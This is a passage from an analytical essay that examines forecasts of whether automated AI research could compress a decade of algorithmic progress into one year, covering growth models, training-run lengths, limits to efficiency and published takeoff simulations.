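Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. It treats AI that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it may understate the effect of superhuman judgement. In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the model is unsuitable for the last stage of Aschenbrenner's timetable, when AI does all the research.

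Tadepalli's definition of an explosion also requires the acceleration to last indefinitely, so some of the draws that don't meet it could still produce the five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in a year that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

### Automating tasks fast enough to outrun the bottleneck

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in a model of the whole economy. Better software and better chips each speed up research on the other, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

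The column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a basic model in which explosive growth requires automating only 13% of tasks, if automation is equal in every sector. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work elsewhere produces a singularity, meaning infinite output in the model, within six years.

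These figures come from a version of the model without bottlenecks. It combines tasks with a Cobb-Douglas formula, in which σ is 1 and enough AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. Under that formula, a million times as much labour on 13% of tasks multiplies total output about sixfold. If every task were strictly necessary, moving people from the automated tasks to the others would raise output by at most 15%.

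When σ is below 1, each further 1% increase in the number of AI workers adds less to output than the last, because the tasks that only people can do limit the total. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening", and they show that growth can still be explosive if automation spreads quickly enough. Automating more of those tasks counteracts the dampening by giving the AI workers more useful work to do.

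In Tadepalli's formula for the human limit, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the limit fourfold when σ is 0.5. If automated labour quadrupled every year, that share would have to halve every year for the limit to keep up. If σ were 0, the share would have to fall by three-quarters each year.

This result concerns what could happen in principle, and Chan and colleagues describe it as indirect evidence. It depends on progress in both hardware and software. The six-year simulation includes investment in new chips and ignores bottlenecks, so it offers little support for compressing a decade of progress into one year on fixed hardware.

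Automating research could also produce much slower growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy that gradually automates both production and research, calibrated to historical data. Growth accelerates very slowly in the model because "weak links" constrain output even after machines have taken over most tasks. The model covers the entire economy, so Aschenbrenner's reply about haircuts applies to it. METR's trend is the closest evidence on how fast automation spreads within AI research alone. That trend has been far quicker, but it comes from short, well-defined tasks, where weak links are least likely to appear.

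## The time that training runs take

A better training method improves the automated researchers only after the laboratory has trained a new model with it and replaced the old copies. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so a laboratory that trained one model after another would finish about four in a year.

Suppose automated researchers find five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of efficiency gains in a year, at a steady pace. To finish within that year, a 90-day training run has to start by about the nine-month mark, when the researchers have found only 3.8 OOMs. Anything they find later has to wait for the following year's model.

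The wait also weakens the feedback loop in which better AI leads to more research. A discovery made just after one training run begins can't be used until the next, so it may take six months to reach the AI workforce. The earlier formula for a growing workforce didn't include this delay, so every gain added researchers immediately.

### Fewer runs or shorter ones

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that a laboratory could get around the delay by doing only one or a few large runs during the year, and collecting several orders of magnitude (OOMs) of algorithmic gains from small experiments before each. He thinks this is likely but finds it "kind of scary", because capability would then rise in large jumps instead of through a series of slightly better models. A run that added 2.5 OOMs would cover half the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in one step.

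Large jumps also carry a technical risk, because gains from separate innovations can overlap. A laboratory that trained only one or two large models would have few chances to discover this at full scale.

Aschenbrenner's alternative is to use part of the efficiency gain to shorten the run. If a new method reaches a given capability with a tenth of the computation, the same chips can finish a 90-day run in 9 days. This uses one of the five OOMs and leaves four, a 10,000-fold gain, for improving the model. Four OOMs are eight years of progress at the old rate, somewhat short of a full decade. The laboratory gives up this OOM only once, because later runs can also take 9 days without a further loss.

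### How long a run should last

Developers choose how long a training run lasts. In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson describe this choice as a compromise between finishing early and other considerations, such as the price of computing power. If progress became much faster, models would go out of date sooner, so developers would have more reason to finish quickly.

So far, runs have been getting longer. Emberson and Edelman (2025), in Epoch AI's *Frontier training runs will likely stop getting longer by around 2027*, examined 38 of the largest language models released after 2020 and found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year. They expect this growth to stop, because a developer who starts a very long run commits to methods and chips that soon become outdated. For a fixed finishing date, the trade-off is roughly

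effective compute ∝ T · e^(−gT)

where T is the length of the run in years and g is the combined yearly improvement in algorithms and chips, in log points. A longer run does more computation, but it has to start earlier, with worse methods and hardware. The best length is 1/g. Emberson and Edelman put algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year (1.10 log points) and the improvement in computing power per dollar at 1.35-fold (0.30). The best length is therefore 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a confidence interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, though the interval extends from August 2025 to September 2029.

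If automation arrived when runs lasted 8.6 months, using one OOM to shorten them would bring them down to 26 days, not 9. But the same rule implies that the best length would change. Five OOMs a year is 11.5 natural-log units, so with fixed hardware the best run would last 1/11.5 of a year, or 32 days. If the laboratory previously trained for 90 days, a 32-day run finishing at the end of the year would produce a model 4.1 OOMs better than the one it started with. A 90-day run would gain 3.8 OOMs and a 9-day run 3.9. The length of the last run therefore makes little difference to the final model, and all three lengths fall short of the full five OOMs.

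More chips would also shorten a run, but a laboratory probably could not get them in time. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing scale lengthens lead times by about a year. The laboratory could instead move chips from experiments to training, but this would slow its research.

Shorter runs also bring better automated researchers into use sooner. The table below repeats the earlier calculation for r = 1.2 and λ = 0.5, but assumes that gains reach the workforce only through new models. Each run starts as soon as the last one finishes, and a 30-day run loses a factor of three in computation. These figures are illustrations, not published forecasts.

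| How gains reach the workforce | 100-fold workforce | 1,000-fold workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.8 OOMs in a year | 2.9 OOMs in a year |
| Through 90-day runs | 2.6 OOMs in a year | 4.6 OOMs in a year |
| Through 30-day runs | 2.9 OOMs in a year | 5 OOMs in 9 months |
| Immediately | 5 OOMs in 8 months | 5 OOMs in 2.4 months |

With a hundredfold workforce, waiting for new models to train removes most of the benefit of feedback, and monthly training runs recover little of it. With a thousandfold workforce, monthly runs are enough to reach five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress within the year. A million-fold workforce would find more than that without any feedback, so training time would mainly affect how much of that progress reached a finished model.

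### Davidson's estimates of the delay

Tom Davidson analysed the problem in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He starts from his estimate that, after full automation, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

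To double the pace of the whole cycle, a laboratory would also have to halve its training time. One more doubling of efficiency would allow this, because the laboratory could train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace would then double after every six doublings of efficiency instead of every five, so acceleration would take about 20% longer. In a very fast explosion, where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, the need to retrain would halve the rate of acceleration.

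Davidson assumes that research stops while a model trains. This overstates the delay, because research can continue during training. He also assumes that a laboratory can spread training across its chips well enough to finish in half the time. If it can't, he says, retraining could slow an explosion much more. The 20% figure applies when automation arrives gradually, so that runs have already become much shorter by the time AI does all the research.

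Aschenbrenner's scenario is closer to a sudden jump, which Davidson modelled separately in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet assumes that a 100-day training run has just produced the first fully automated researcher and that algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as today. The laboratory then uses half of its training chips for research and the other half to keep training the same model with the latest methods. The table shows how many months pass before efficiency becomes infinite in the spreadsheet.

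| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long when the first run took 100 days, and about twice as long when it took 30. The delay is greatest at the start, because early improvements add little to the 100 days of training already in the model. If the pace doubles after three software doublings, effective training computation grows only 2.5-fold in the first 100 days and 13-fold in the first 200. A rough reconstruction from these figures suggests that it would take about 14 months to grow by five OOMs, slightly longer than the year in Aschenbrenner's claim. Without retraining, it would take less than five months.

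Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs have already become shorter or AI improves a great deal without retraining. His spreadsheet may be too pessimistic because it leaves out improvements made without retraining. It may also be too optimistic because it assumes that a single model is trained continuously, whereas a new model design might require starting again from scratch. Chan and colleagues say that nobody has direct evidence of how much the time needed for training would slow progress.

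### Whether training time changes the threshold

In Davidson's analysis, the need to retrain slows acceleration but doesn't raise the value of r at which acceleration becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model in which feedback arrives after a delay, and the general speed of development doesn't affect the threshold there either. A change in speed scales the feedback and the growing difficulty of research equally, so it doesn't change which is stronger.

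Acceleration can continue indefinitely only if runs also keep getting shorter. In Eth and Davidson's example, the first run takes two months. An unlimited number of runs would then take 20 months in total if each took 90% as long as the last, or 8 months if each took 75% as long. However, a laboratory can't use the same gain in efficiency both to shorten a run and to improve the model. Eth and Davidson accept that a laboratory might not be able to keep shortening its runs while progress continues to accelerate.

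Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". He shows that growth can't approach infinity at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. If every generation takes at least a week, for example, an infinite number of generations can't finish by any date, however much each one improves on the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while, but Ord expects this to end when the generation time can't fall any further.

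Aschenbrenner's claim doesn't require infinite growth, so a minimum training time doesn't refute it. Ten successive 36-day runs, each adding half an OOM, would produce five OOMs in a year without the runs getting any shorter.

### Improving a model without retraining it

Developers usually train a leading model in two phases. Pretraining takes longer and gives the model most of its abilities, and post-training adjusts its behaviour or strengthens particular skills. A laboratory can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model, write better prompts for it, connect it to new tools or speed up the code that runs it. These changes could improve automated researchers without another long pretraining run.

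Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which individual post-training improvements often had the same effect in a particular domain as 5 times as much training computation, and occasionally 100 times as much. They also cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improved language models by the equivalent of a 3-fold increase in computation each year. Anthropic put the gain from more efficient training algorithms at 2.8-fold a year. These rates are 0.48 and 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, so post-training, which needs no new pretraining run, may have supplied about half of the combined progress.

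Aschenbrenner counts most gains of this kind as unhobbling, which he leaves out of his five OOMs. These gains could still help automated researchers find those five OOMs sooner. He considers it highly plausible that an intelligence explosion would begin with a new way of applying reinforcement learning to existing models, worth a couple of OOMs by itself.

Anthropic's estimate doesn't show that post-training alone could sustain this pace, because developers were also regularly replacing the underlying pretrained models. Eth and Davidson point out that post-training has also begun to take longer as developers rely on it more for new abilities. Some gains in running speed require training a new model, too. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Aschenbrenner's example of a tenfold speed-up, was a separate model that Google had to train.

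Once AI surpasses human experts, post-training will also need better data than people can supply. Forethought expects that AI systems will have to produce this data from scratch, which would add further delay. However, reinforcement learning can already generate some training data that is better than what humans produce.

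## How much improvement is left to find

However fast automated researchers work, they can gain five more orders of magnitude (OOMs) only if methods that efficient exist. Eth and Davidson point out in their Forethought report that there must be a limit, because a fixed stock of chips can run only a finite number of different programs and one of them must be the best. This argument doesn't establish how far away the limit is, and the published estimates depend heavily on guesswork.

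### Cheaper models and better models

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that 25 more OOMs would be impossible if that meant training a model as good as GPT-4 with that much less compute. GPT-4's training took roughly 10²⁵ operations, so fewer than about ten would remain. The true minimum must be far higher. If a system had to read a billion words to learn what GPT-4 knows, and spent only one operation on each, training would take 10⁹ operations and the possible saving would be 16 OOMs.

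Aschenbrenner adds that better algorithms could still produce results that would take 25 OOMs more hardware with current designs. Both statements can be true because a developer can use a better method either to match an old model with less computation or to build a better model with the same amount. A five-OOM improvement would let a laboratory match GPT-4 with between a tenth and a thirtieth of the computation that GPT-2 took. If the laboratory instead used as much computation as GPT-4 took, the same improvement would produce a model that the old methods could match only with 100,000 times as much.

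Davidson and Houlden think the room for savings could be much smaller than the room for improvement. For example, nobody could train a human-level AI with the computation GPT-4 uses to produce a single token. The room for improvement is harder to measure. No laboratory can afford to run old methods at 100,000 times their original scale, so researchers have to extrapolate the old performance curves.

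The jump Aschenbrenner describes, from expert-level to far superhuman AI, depends on building better models at a given cost, but the feedback loop also benefits when existing capabilities become cheaper. If those savings ran out early, the AI workforce could add research capacity only by becoming more capable.

Most measurements so far are of how much less training it takes to match an older model. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre training* gives a very uncertain estimate that matching GPT-3 now takes 170 times less computation, a gain of 2.2 OOMs. The 700-fold reduction in the training time needed to match GPT-2 is 2.8 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the gains they predict are much larger than any in the historical record. That record is weaker evidence against their prediction than it seems, because it mostly covers reductions in the training needed for the same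 performance, while they are predicting better models.

### Aschenbrenner's reasons for optimism

Five more OOMs would take another decade at the recent rate, and Aschenbrenner thinks a field that has just gained five OOMs can probably gain five more. Researchers had not hit a limit by 2024, but the trend could look the same whether the limit was 6 OOMs away or 60. If the present were a random point in the field's total progress, measured in OOMs, there would be an even chance that at least as much progress lay ahead as behind.

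According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also thinks that a large share of the world's best technical talent will be working on AI by the end of the decade and will have found many of the easiest improvements, so progress may slow afterwards. His slower timetable puts full automation in 2028 or 2029, when many of those improvements would already have been found.

He also cites the simplicity of past breakthroughs. Normalisation just keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, and he describes Chinchilla's division of the training budget as fixing a bug in earlier work. Large gains from simple changes suggest that the field is still young, although researchers tend to find simple ideas first.

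Current designs are also wasteful. Meta's Llama 3 uses as much computation to predict the word "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question. Models reason by writing out their thoughts, and Aschenbrenner expects that reasoning internally would be far more efficient. But removing any one kind of waste saves a limited amount. If a model could predict nine words in ten without any computation, it would save one OOM. Reaching five OOMs would take several such improvements that don't overlap.

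His last argument is that people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI models need. The brain shows that such learning is physically possible, but learning from less data doesn't necessarily take less computation. On Davidson and Houlden's figures, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations for each piece of data it takes in. A language model with a trillion parameters uses about 6 × 10¹² operations per token in training, about 170 times fewer. People may therefore need less data partly because their brains do more computation on each piece. Evolution also shaped the brain's design over a very long time, and the comparison doesn't show that researchers could find an equally good design in a year.

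### Measuring the gap to human learning

Davidson and Houlden estimate that training efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude between full automation and the "effective limits" of software. They start by estimating how much less efficient AI training will be than human learning.

1. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so learning to adulthood takes about 10²⁴ operations.
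3. They assume that a developer uses 10²⁸ operations to train the first AI that can fully automate AI research.
4. They also assume that this AI, once trained, does as much useful research per operation as a human expert.
5. Its training is therefore 10²⁸/10²⁴, or 10,000 times, less efficient than human learning, a gap of 4 OOMs.

Human learning is estimated to be about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more compute-efficient than AI training, with a range of 2 to 6 OOMs because both the brain's computation and the size of the training run are uncertain. If human learning were the best possible, the central estimate would leave room for one OOM less than the five in Aschenbrenner's claim. His claim therefore probably requires methods that learn more efficiently than people do.

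Davidson and Houlden list several ways this could happen.

| Possible gain over human learning | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Training on enough data for the brain's size | 10–100,000 | 1–5 |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
| Learning from better material | 3–300 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Escaping biological constraints, such as slow signals | 3–100 | 0.5–2 |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |
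| Using a better learning algorithm | 3–30 | 0.5–1.5 |
| Coordinating without the limits of language | 3–10 | 0.5–1 |

These gains add up to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden reduce the upper figure to 10, because 14 seems extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. Adding 4 to 10 OOMs to the gap of 2 to 6 gives the full range of 6 to 16.

The first row is the most speculative step and has the widest range. It treats the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between neurons) as the parameters of a language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law implies an optimum of about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, or 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens for a brain. Davidson and Houlden count one piece of data per second of life, or only 10⁹ in thirty years. If the brain followed this law, a smaller network trained on much more data could match it with about 4.5 OOMs less computation.

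They admit that the brain may follow a completely different law. Counting one piece of data per second is also arbitrary, since the senses take in far more than one word's worth of information in that time. The smaller network would save computation by using more data, so it would lack the data efficiency that Aschenbrenner admires in people. A laboratory would have to find or generate the extra data.

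Without this row, the low end of the full range falls from 6 OOMs to the 5 that Aschenbrenner needs. The remaining factors are also guesses. Better coordination, for instance, would help AI systems work together but wouldn't make any of them cheaper to train. Davidson and Houlden call the distance to the limits a massive remaining uncertainty.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that 9 to 15 OOMs of improvement remain, with a midpoint of 12. It isn't independent support for the estimate above, because it uses the same 4 to 10 OOMs for gains beyond human learning. Its total differs because it assumes a training run of 10²⁹ operations, which makes the gap to human learning 5 OOMs. Under this method, the more computation the first automated researcher's training run needs, the larger the estimated room for improvement.

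### Algorithms that stopped improving

Other areas of computing show that progress can stop. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) uses 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace the history of 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains methods that solve the same problem exactly, such as sorting a list. The paper counts a new method as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem.

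About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a new method made a previously intractable problem manageable. Eth and Davidson summarise the results for problems with a billion items: close to half the families saw almost no gain, around a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and around a quarter doubled in less than a year.

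Sorting shows how a large gain can end at a hard limit. Sorting a million items with a simple method that compares every pair takes around 10¹² steps. Better methods take about 20 million, a gain of 4.7 OOMs. Mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing items can do fundamentally better.

Progress can also be very fast and then stop. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a much faster way to build optimal binary search trees, which arrange data so that a computer can look it up quickly. The previous method's running time grew exponentially with the size of the problem. Two other researchers improved considerably on Knuth's method the same year, and half a century later theirs was still the best exact method by Sherry and Thompson's measure.

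The share of algorithm families that improved fell after the 1970s. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some methods were already optimal, that researchers had used up the easy ideas, or that attention had moved to approximate methods. Only the first is a true limit. A large automated workforce could overcome a lack of attention and might overcome a shortage of easy ideas.

These results are only a loose guide to AI. The survey covers problems with exact answers, but training a language model is an approximate process with no known optimum. Language models have already improved by several orders of magnitude, so they have little in common with the families that never improved. The survey shows that rapid progress in the past doesn't guarantee more, but it doesn't suggest that AI is close to a limit.

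### Slowing down before the limit

Five OOMs of progress within a year would probably require more than five OOMs of room for improvement, because improvements are likely to become harder to find as the limit approaches. Davidson and Houlden model this by assuming that r, the returns to research effort, falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, their central value, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress then begins to slow.

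The table applies this assumption to a laboratory whose progress starts at ten times a baseline of 0.5 OOMs a year, with λ set to 0.5 and a workforce that grows with efficiency. Without a limit, the same laboratory would gain five OOMs in about eight months. These figures are illustrations, not published forecasts.

| Distance to the limit | Gain before progress starts to slow | Gain in the first year |
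|---|---|---|
| 6 OOMs | 1.0 OOMs | 3.7 OOMs |
| 11 OOMs | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 16 OOMs | 2.7 | 5.7 |

Five orders of magnitude of improvement are possible even at the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, but they would take several years, compared with about one year at the midpoint. A limit on improvement could therefore prevent a decade of progress from happening in one year even if five orders of magnitude are available.

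Davidson and Houlden warn that the assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until the last order of magnitude, or they might collapse much earlier, for example if further progress needed experiments too large for the available chips.

### Gains since the essay

Researchers have already found some of the improvement that remained in June 2024. At 0.5 OOMs a year, algorithms improved by about 1.2 OOMs between then and October 2026. At Ho's best guess of 1 OOM a year, they improved by 2.3. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's catch-up rates would imply 2.8 to 4.2. One objection in the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* is that such estimates include models like xAI's Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily match the performance of such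 models with far less computation.

Aschenbrenner counts his five OOMs from when AI takes over the research, not from 2024. If that happens in 2028 and progress continues at 0.5 OOMs a year until then, his claim requires that about seven OOMs of improvement were still available when he wrote the essay. Some of the waste he identified has not shrunk since. Reasoning models, which developers began releasing later in 2024, write out far more of their thinking than GPT-4 did, so a way for models to reason internally could now save more compute.

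Davidson and Houlden measure their 6 to 16 OOMs from the point of full automation, so subtracting all progress since 2024 would count some of it twice. Their estimate should shrink only if better algorithms mean the first automated researcher takes less compute to train than they assumed. If training it took 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁸, the training would be 3 OOMs less efficient than human learning instead of 4, and the whole range would fall by one OOM.

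They also account for the easier discoveries that people will make before automation. They expect about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, so they lower their central value of r from 1.7 to 1.2. If AI tools speed up research before they can fully automate it, even fewer easy gains will remain when full automation arrives.

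## Forecasts from models of the whole process

A few researchers have combined the starting speed-up, the feedback from better AI and the growing difficulty of research in a single model. *Situational Awareness* relied on an early model of this kind, which Tom Davidson built in 2023. Davidson's model linked three formulas, one each for the production of goods and services, hardware research and software research, according to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*. Later models cover in more detail how software changes once AI does all the research.

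### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation from the case that the five interviewed researchers considered, in which AI increases research labour 900-fold. Computing power stays fixed from then on. Like Eth and Davidson, they count an improvement as one doubling of software if it is worth twice as many copies. Each pass through the simulation covers one doubling:

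1. Double the level of software.
2. Add the time this took to the clock.
3. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)).
4. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the limit of possible improvement.

Here p is the overall exponent for extra copies when the supply of chips is fixed. Labour has half the weight in research, so with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25 the central values are

p = 0.5 × λ = 0.3

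r = 0.5 × λ/β = 1.2

Their r is half the uncorrected ratio λ/β because it is already adjusted for fixed experiment compute. Progress still accelerates when r is above 1.

They assume that software, measured this way, doubled every three months before automation. If automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes 11 days and the second takes about 3% less time. They run the simulation many times, drawing four inputs at random each time.

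| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in OOMs | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They sample the distance to the limit uniformly from its range and the other inputs uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so an initial speed-up of 2 to 4 times is as likely as one of 16 to 32 times. In about 42% of samples, progress starts at no less than ten times the old pace.

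### Where the inputs come from

Davidson and Houlden compare several ways of estimating the starting speed-up, some of which come from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about automated AI research.

| Method | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers guess the overall effect | 10 |
| The same researchers guess the effect of each source of gain separately | 28 |
| Researchers guess how much they would slow down with a tenth of the computing power | 21 |
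| The *AI 2027* forecasters add up specific gains | 5 for an AI that excels at coding, 417 for one that matches the best researchers |
| A formula with the median values of λ and labour's weight | 15 |

Their median of 8 is lower than most of these figures. They chose it partly because weaker AI systems will already have sped up research and found some of the easy improvements by then. None of the methods uses an observed speed-up, and most depend on guesses by small groups of researchers.

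The size of the starting workforce also matters. With p at 0.3, the million-fold increase that Aschenbrenner expects would make progress 63 times as fast, about twice the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. Davidson and Houlden reject a much larger starting workforce because AI would have to improve a great deal to supply it, so much of the explosion would be over before the simulation began.

They reach their median r in a series of steps, starting from the estimate for computer vision.

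| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Progress before full automation uses up easier ideas | 1.2 |

The two upward adjustments rest largely on judgement, and without them the series would end at about 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range. Davidson and Houlden also cut r by only a quarter to account for experiment compute, arguing that the number of experiments close in size to the best models hasn't grown anyway and that post-training needs fewer large experiments. Ho and Whitfill cut it by two-thirds, which in the same series would leave r at about 0.5, and progress in a typical run would slow down from the start.

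### How often the simulation produces a decade in a year

Davidson and Houlden report their results in years of overall AI progress, including progress from hardware. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so one of their years is about one order of magnitude (OOM). They attribute half of that OOM to software. A decade of algorithmic progress therefore equals five of their years, or about five OOMs, which matches Aschenbrenner's figure.

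| Version of the simulation | At least 3 years of progress in one | At least 10 years in one |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 18% |
| With time for retraining | 57% | 19% |
| With a gradual approach to full automation | 59% | 32% |

The 18% refers to ten OOMs, twice what Aschenbrenner claims. His five OOMs lie between the two published thresholds, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives a share of about 40%. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software alone has recently made training about 0.6 OOMs more efficient each year. At that rate, five OOMs equal slightly more than four of their years, and the interpolated share rises to about 45%.

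These are rough figures for the fastest twelve months of each run, so the share for the first year could be lower. Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one significant figure of their results seriously. They leave out growth in computing power, which would add to the total.

Including retraining in the simulation barely changes the results, although in Davidson's separate spreadsheet it could triple the length of an explosion. In the simulation, Davidson and Houlden assume that their starting speed-up already accounts for training time, so retraining affects only how the pace changes afterwards. The spreadsheet instead starts with a 100-day training run that the laboratory has to improve on. If training runs are still that long when automation arrives, the simulation probably gives too high a share.

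In the gradual version, AI's contribution to research grows over five years. Davidson and Houlden attribute this version's higher shares to more favourable inputs. They raise the median r to 1.7 and the distance to the limit to 14 OOMs because the simulation begins before people and weaker AI systems have used up the easier improvements.

Davidson and Houlden illustrate such gains with a guess by Ryan Greenblatt about a million-fold increase in effective compute. He guesses it could turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers working at 30 times human speed into 30 million far more capable ones working at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden consider 30 years of progress in one year implausible without a completely new approach to AI.

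### A model based on research taste

*AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project forecasters behind *AI 2027*, instead argues that an explosion would depend mainly on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

The model has three stages. AI first takes over all coding, then develops research taste as good as the best human researcher's, and finally improves itself without human help. Coding labour helps a laboratory run experiments faster, experiment compute limits how many it can run, and research taste determines how much progress each one yields. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste, and software efficiency follows a version of Jones's law of motion.

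Once AI has taken over coding, further improvements at it help less and less because the laboratory runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest intelligence explosions in the model therefore require research taste to improve faster than ideas become harder to find. To estimate how fast taste will improve, the forecasters look at how quickly past AI systems moved through the range of human ability on various measures.

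With the AI Futures Project's median inputs, improvements in research taste alone don't sustain acceleration, because each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the one before. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of runs. The ratio between the lengths of successive doublings is 2^(1/r − 1), so the median case corresponds to an r of about 0.79 in Davidson and Houlden's simulation. Their median r is 1.2, so the AI Futures Project is less optimistic than they are about self-sustaining acceleration.

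It still forecasts a substantial chance of very fast progress, partly because it allows computing power to keep growing. With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year in 26% of runs and in under three years in 43%. Lifland raises these figures to 30% and 60% to account for factors the model omits, such as AI speeding up hardware production and laboratories moving to research that needs less computing power. The project defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

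The 26% isn't a direct estimate of Aschenbrenner's claim. The period it covers starts when AI has automated coding, while people may still be better at choosing experiments, and ends at a level of ability instead of a gain in efficiency. Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimate that *AI 2027* describes about ten OOMs of progress in the 13 months from an AI that surpasses human coders to superintelligence. If that is right, superintelligence is a much more demanding target than five OOMs. About 20% of the runs of their own model are faster than *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project's model, after a correction in January 2026, gives a 38% chance of progress at least as fast as the *AI 2027* median.

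The forecast also depends on when automation arrives. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model as too sensitive to assumptions about time horizons. One parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In the AI Futures model, early automation tends to be followed by fast progress. In 17% of all runs, taste alone produces stronger acceleration than *AI 2027* assumed, and this share rises to 35% among runs where AI surpasses human coders in 2027. METR's simpler model covers only the period before full automation, so it can't provide a second estimate of what follows.

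Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, trusts the model more to predict the date of automation than the speed of an explosion. He thinks disagreements about how to model the explosion currently matter more than evidence about any particular input.

### The shape of the growth

The law of motion predicts infinite efficiency when r stays above 1. Ord shows that this prediction depends on the simplifying assumptions that the pace rises as a fixed power of efficiency and that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Changing either assumption can produce a different kind of growth.

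| Assumption | Growth that follows |
|---|---|
| The pace rises as a fixed power of efficiency, without delay | Infinite at a finite date |
| The pace rises with the logarithm of efficiency, without delay | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
| Gains per round keep rising in percentage terms, but each round takes a minimum time | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
| Each round gives the same percentage gain, and rounds shorten to a minimum length | Speeds up, then settles into faster exponential growth |
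| Improvement has a ceiling | Eventually levels off |

Ord finds a combination of the last two cases plausible. Progress would accelerate as AI replaced people and shortened each round of research, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate before slowing near a limit. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of human-only progress every year. A steady phase at that rate would match Aschenbrenner's claim if it lasted long enough.

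He also warns against predicting the course of an explosion from its early growth. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential, but the measure would never become infinite if that pattern continued. The returns to research effort could also rise or fall later, so an r above 1 over a limited period is only partial evidence that acceleration will continue.

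The apparent rate of progress also depends on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly steadily in Elo rating, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Effective compute is similarly imperfect as a measure of general ability. Ord doubts that even unlimited effective compute would let current designs succeed in fields without a clear way to score answers. A gain of five orders of magnitude might therefore improve some kinds of work much more than others.

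### Reaching ten times today's pace

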